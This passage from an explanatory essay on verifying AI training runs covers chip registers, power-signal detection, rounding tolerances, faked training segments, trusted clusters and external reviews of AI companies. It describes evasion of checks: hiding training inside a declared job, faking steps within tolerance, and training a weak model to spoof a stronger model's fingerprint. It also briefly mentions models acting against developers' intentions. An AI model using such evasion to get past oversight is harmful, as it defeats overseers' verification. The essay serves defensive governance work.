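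This accounting covers only chips that inspectors know about. Shavit proposes an international register of each chip's transfers from the factory to its owner, so that the last recorded holder is responsible for any missing chips. Inspectors would visit randomly chosen chips and read the hashes stored on them.

In 2023, Shavit estimated how many inspectors it would take to catch a secret training run of 10^25 operations in a world with ten million chips. To finish in 30 days, the run would need about 1,300 chips working at full speed. Inspectors would have to examine about 19,000 chips a month to have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the world's stock of chips. The estimate also assumes that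 the chips record hashes of their memory and that nobody has stockpiled unregistered chips.

Electricity use and network traffic can provide other clues. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software trained on such signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but that power use alone can't distinguish it from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. If 5% of honestly declared jobs were wrongly flagged, screening 1,000 of them would produce 50 false alarms. That number is tolerable if alarms only prompt questions, but far too high if they lead to accusations. A state with something to hide would also try to disguise the signals. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies this problem using measurements of the current drawn by an NVIDIA chip, including some taken while training was hidden inside a job declared as answering users.

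### Rounding as measurement error

Even an honest re-run rarely produces exactly the recorded weights. Chips keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. A chip that keeps seven digits calculates 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 as 0, but gets 1 if it does the subtraction first. Thousands of chips working together don't always add their numbers in the same order, and the small differences build up over many steps.

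A checker therefore needs a tolerance, much as a laboratory needs a margin of error for an isotope ratio. Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance by re-running segments of the checker's own training and allowing a margin above the largest error. For one type of image model, it ranged from 5% to 84%. In one test, the developer had computed 35 of a segment's 50 steps and faked the rest. The segment passed because its error of 58% was below the tolerance of 65%.

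A tight tolerance causes false alarms. If one honestly reported segment in 1,000 fails by chance, 26% of honest developers will have at least one failure in 300 checks. A failed check should therefore lead to another re-run before anyone makes an accusation. Both sides should also measure the normal differences on the types of chip actually used and agree on the tolerance in advance, because a developer that fails a check will argue for a looser one.

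*Plumbline* (2026), which sets out ways to find faults in the training of language models, requires values that rounding can't affect to match exactly. Where a tolerance might hide a particular fault, the test plants that fault in a copy of the data and passes only if it detects the planted fault. An unfinished comparison counts as inconclusive, not as a pass.

### Borrowing from the laboratories

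Checkers from rival states would make it harder to dismiss a finding as biased. For the same amount of work, they would be more likely to catch cheating if each checked a separate sample than if they followed the OPCW's practice and both examined the same material. If American and Chinese checkers re-run the same 300 segments, they have a 95% chance of catching a developer who faked 1% of them. If each draws 300 segments separately, the chance rises to nearly 99.8%. Each side could then re-run any segment the other flags, which would still protect the developer against a false accusation.

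Rival checkers may not have the same equipment, though. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to over a dozen countries, and a re-run on different chips needs a looser tolerance. Developers would refuse to send their weights to a competitor's country, and their own government might forbid it, as American law forbids sending chemical samples abroad. Both teams would probably have to use the same machines in one place. A hidden flaw in those machines would then mislead both teams, just as a dirty trowel contaminates every portion of a sample that is divided later.

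Labelling files with codes would hide the developer's identity even less well than it hides the origin of an unusual swipe sample. Few companies train the largest models, so a model's size and design narrow down who made it, and its answers can reveal which company it was. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) examines methods that identify a model by its answers, and shows that a dishonest seller can train a weak model to imitate a stronger one's "fingerprint". But a developer can't disguise a model this way before a check, because retraining would change the weights so that they no longer matched the registered hash.

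Automation could provide some of the protection against analyst bias that codes provide for swipes. If software that both sides have examined re-runs the segments and prints the errors, an analyst has little chance to favour anyone. People would still have to judge borderline results, and they would know whose model it was.

Blind tests with planted faults look more promising. An inspectorate could mix honest segments with false ones as controls, in which it had secretly changed 5% of the data or invented a checkpoint. Checkers who passed the false segments, through carelessness or dishonesty, or who failed the honest ones would be unreliable. Training a separate large model as a control would be far too expensive, so the inspectorate could instead alter the data in one real segment and retrain only that segment, for perhaps a ten-thousandth of the cost of the full run. The control would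 be hard to recognise because it would come from the same model as the real segments.

These tests measure only how well checkers detect faults that someone has thought of. They also need the developer's permission and a secret list of the controls. If a result leaked without the list, a rival could present a planted fault as proof of cheating, as Russia did with the OPCW's control sample in the Salisbury case.

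The accused developer hardly needs a retained copy of the files, because it already has the originals and can use the registered hash to show that they are the right ones. It does need the checker's record of the software, chip type, tolerance and final weights from the re-run. Without these it could only deny the result. Inspectors have more need of a retained copy, in case the original files disappear. They could keep an encrypted copy that opens only with keys from both sides.

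Disagreements should be easier to resolve than they were over the warhead fragments from Iraq, because testing a file does not use it up. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could re-run a disputed segment and save checkpoints closer together. The two sides could then compare results halfway through the segment, pick the half where the results first differ, and divide it again. Ten rounds would narrow a segment of 1,000 steps to a single step, which both sides could compute on a third machine. This would work well for a clear contradiction. Where small rounding differences have added up, there may be no single step to find, and the result should be "inconclusive". An agreement would need to set in advance how many inconclusive segments a developer may have before inspectors check more.

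### Where the checking could take place

The simplest place for a re-run is the developer's own data centre, which has the right chips and lets the weights stay on site. But the developer controls the machines, so it could make them display the expected answer without doing the calculation. Inspectors watching on site would face a similar problem to the one at Parchin, where cameras could show Iranian staff wiping a surface but not how well they did it. Inspectors could choose the machines at random and bring some of their own, though a few machines may not have enough memory for a large model.

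Shavit's alternative is a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer would first hand over only hashes of the transcript, then load the full files onto the cluster. Software there would check them against the hashes, re-run the chosen segments and test whether the model broke any agreed rule, and only the results would leave the cluster.

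The cluster could be much smaller than the data centre it checks. If a developer trained a model on 100,000 chips for 100 days, repeating 3% of the work in the same time would take 3,000 chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost $90 million, which is modest for an agreement between great powers. Finding chips that both sides trust would be harder. China's likely doubts about attestation by American chips would apply here too, and the United States would be just as wary of Chinese ones. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Each side could take apart a random selection of the chips before the cluster opened, but might miss a well-hidden flaw.

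Releasing only a "pass" or "fail" from the cluster would protect trade secrets but leave other governments as poorly informed as readers of the OPCW's Douma report, which gave almost no measurements. Releasing the error for each segment, the tolerance and the results for the planted controls would let outsiders judge how clear the result was while revealing very little about the model.

### What outside reviewers do now

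Outside reviews of AI companies still fall far short of this. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might act against their developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or black out parts of it, but did neither. The nearest equivalent in weapons inspections would be reading a state's declaration without visiting the plant. This can expose weak reasoning, but it can't reveal a false record that is internally consistent.

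Access has improved since then. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. It also said evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto what they publish. Evaluators inside a company can ask for raw logs and talk to the staff who made them, which makes a false record harder to maintain.

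Outside readers still have to take much on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could at least state that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The arrangement resembles the OPCW's classified annexes, except that every member state, including the accused one, can read those annexes.

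Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late, because a dangerous model could already do harm inside the company during development. The same objection applies to a transcript that checkers see only after training ends. Checks after each stage of training would help, provided that the selection of records to check stays unpredictable.

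From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit covers compliance with the Act's obligations and the company's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) describes a narrower audit of compliance with the section on the safety frameworks that developers must publish. Under either reading, the auditor mainly checks whether a company follows the rules and its own stated procedures, which probably doesn't require re-running any training.

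The law does give auditors one power that METR lacked for its October review. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But the developer picks the auditor, so a company could look for a lenient one, whereas the OPCW's Director-General picks the laboratories. A more basic difficulty, according to Cotra, is that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. A checker can test the claim "we trained this model on this data", but could not test "this model is safe" even with a perfect transcript.

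Developers could start keeping checkable records before any treaty requires them. Shavit suggests that companies publish hashes of the transcripts of their large training runs and let other companies practise verifying them. An Illinois auditor could ask for the same hashes each year. This would stop a developer from altering the records of a declared run after an incident, but it would not reveal a secret run.
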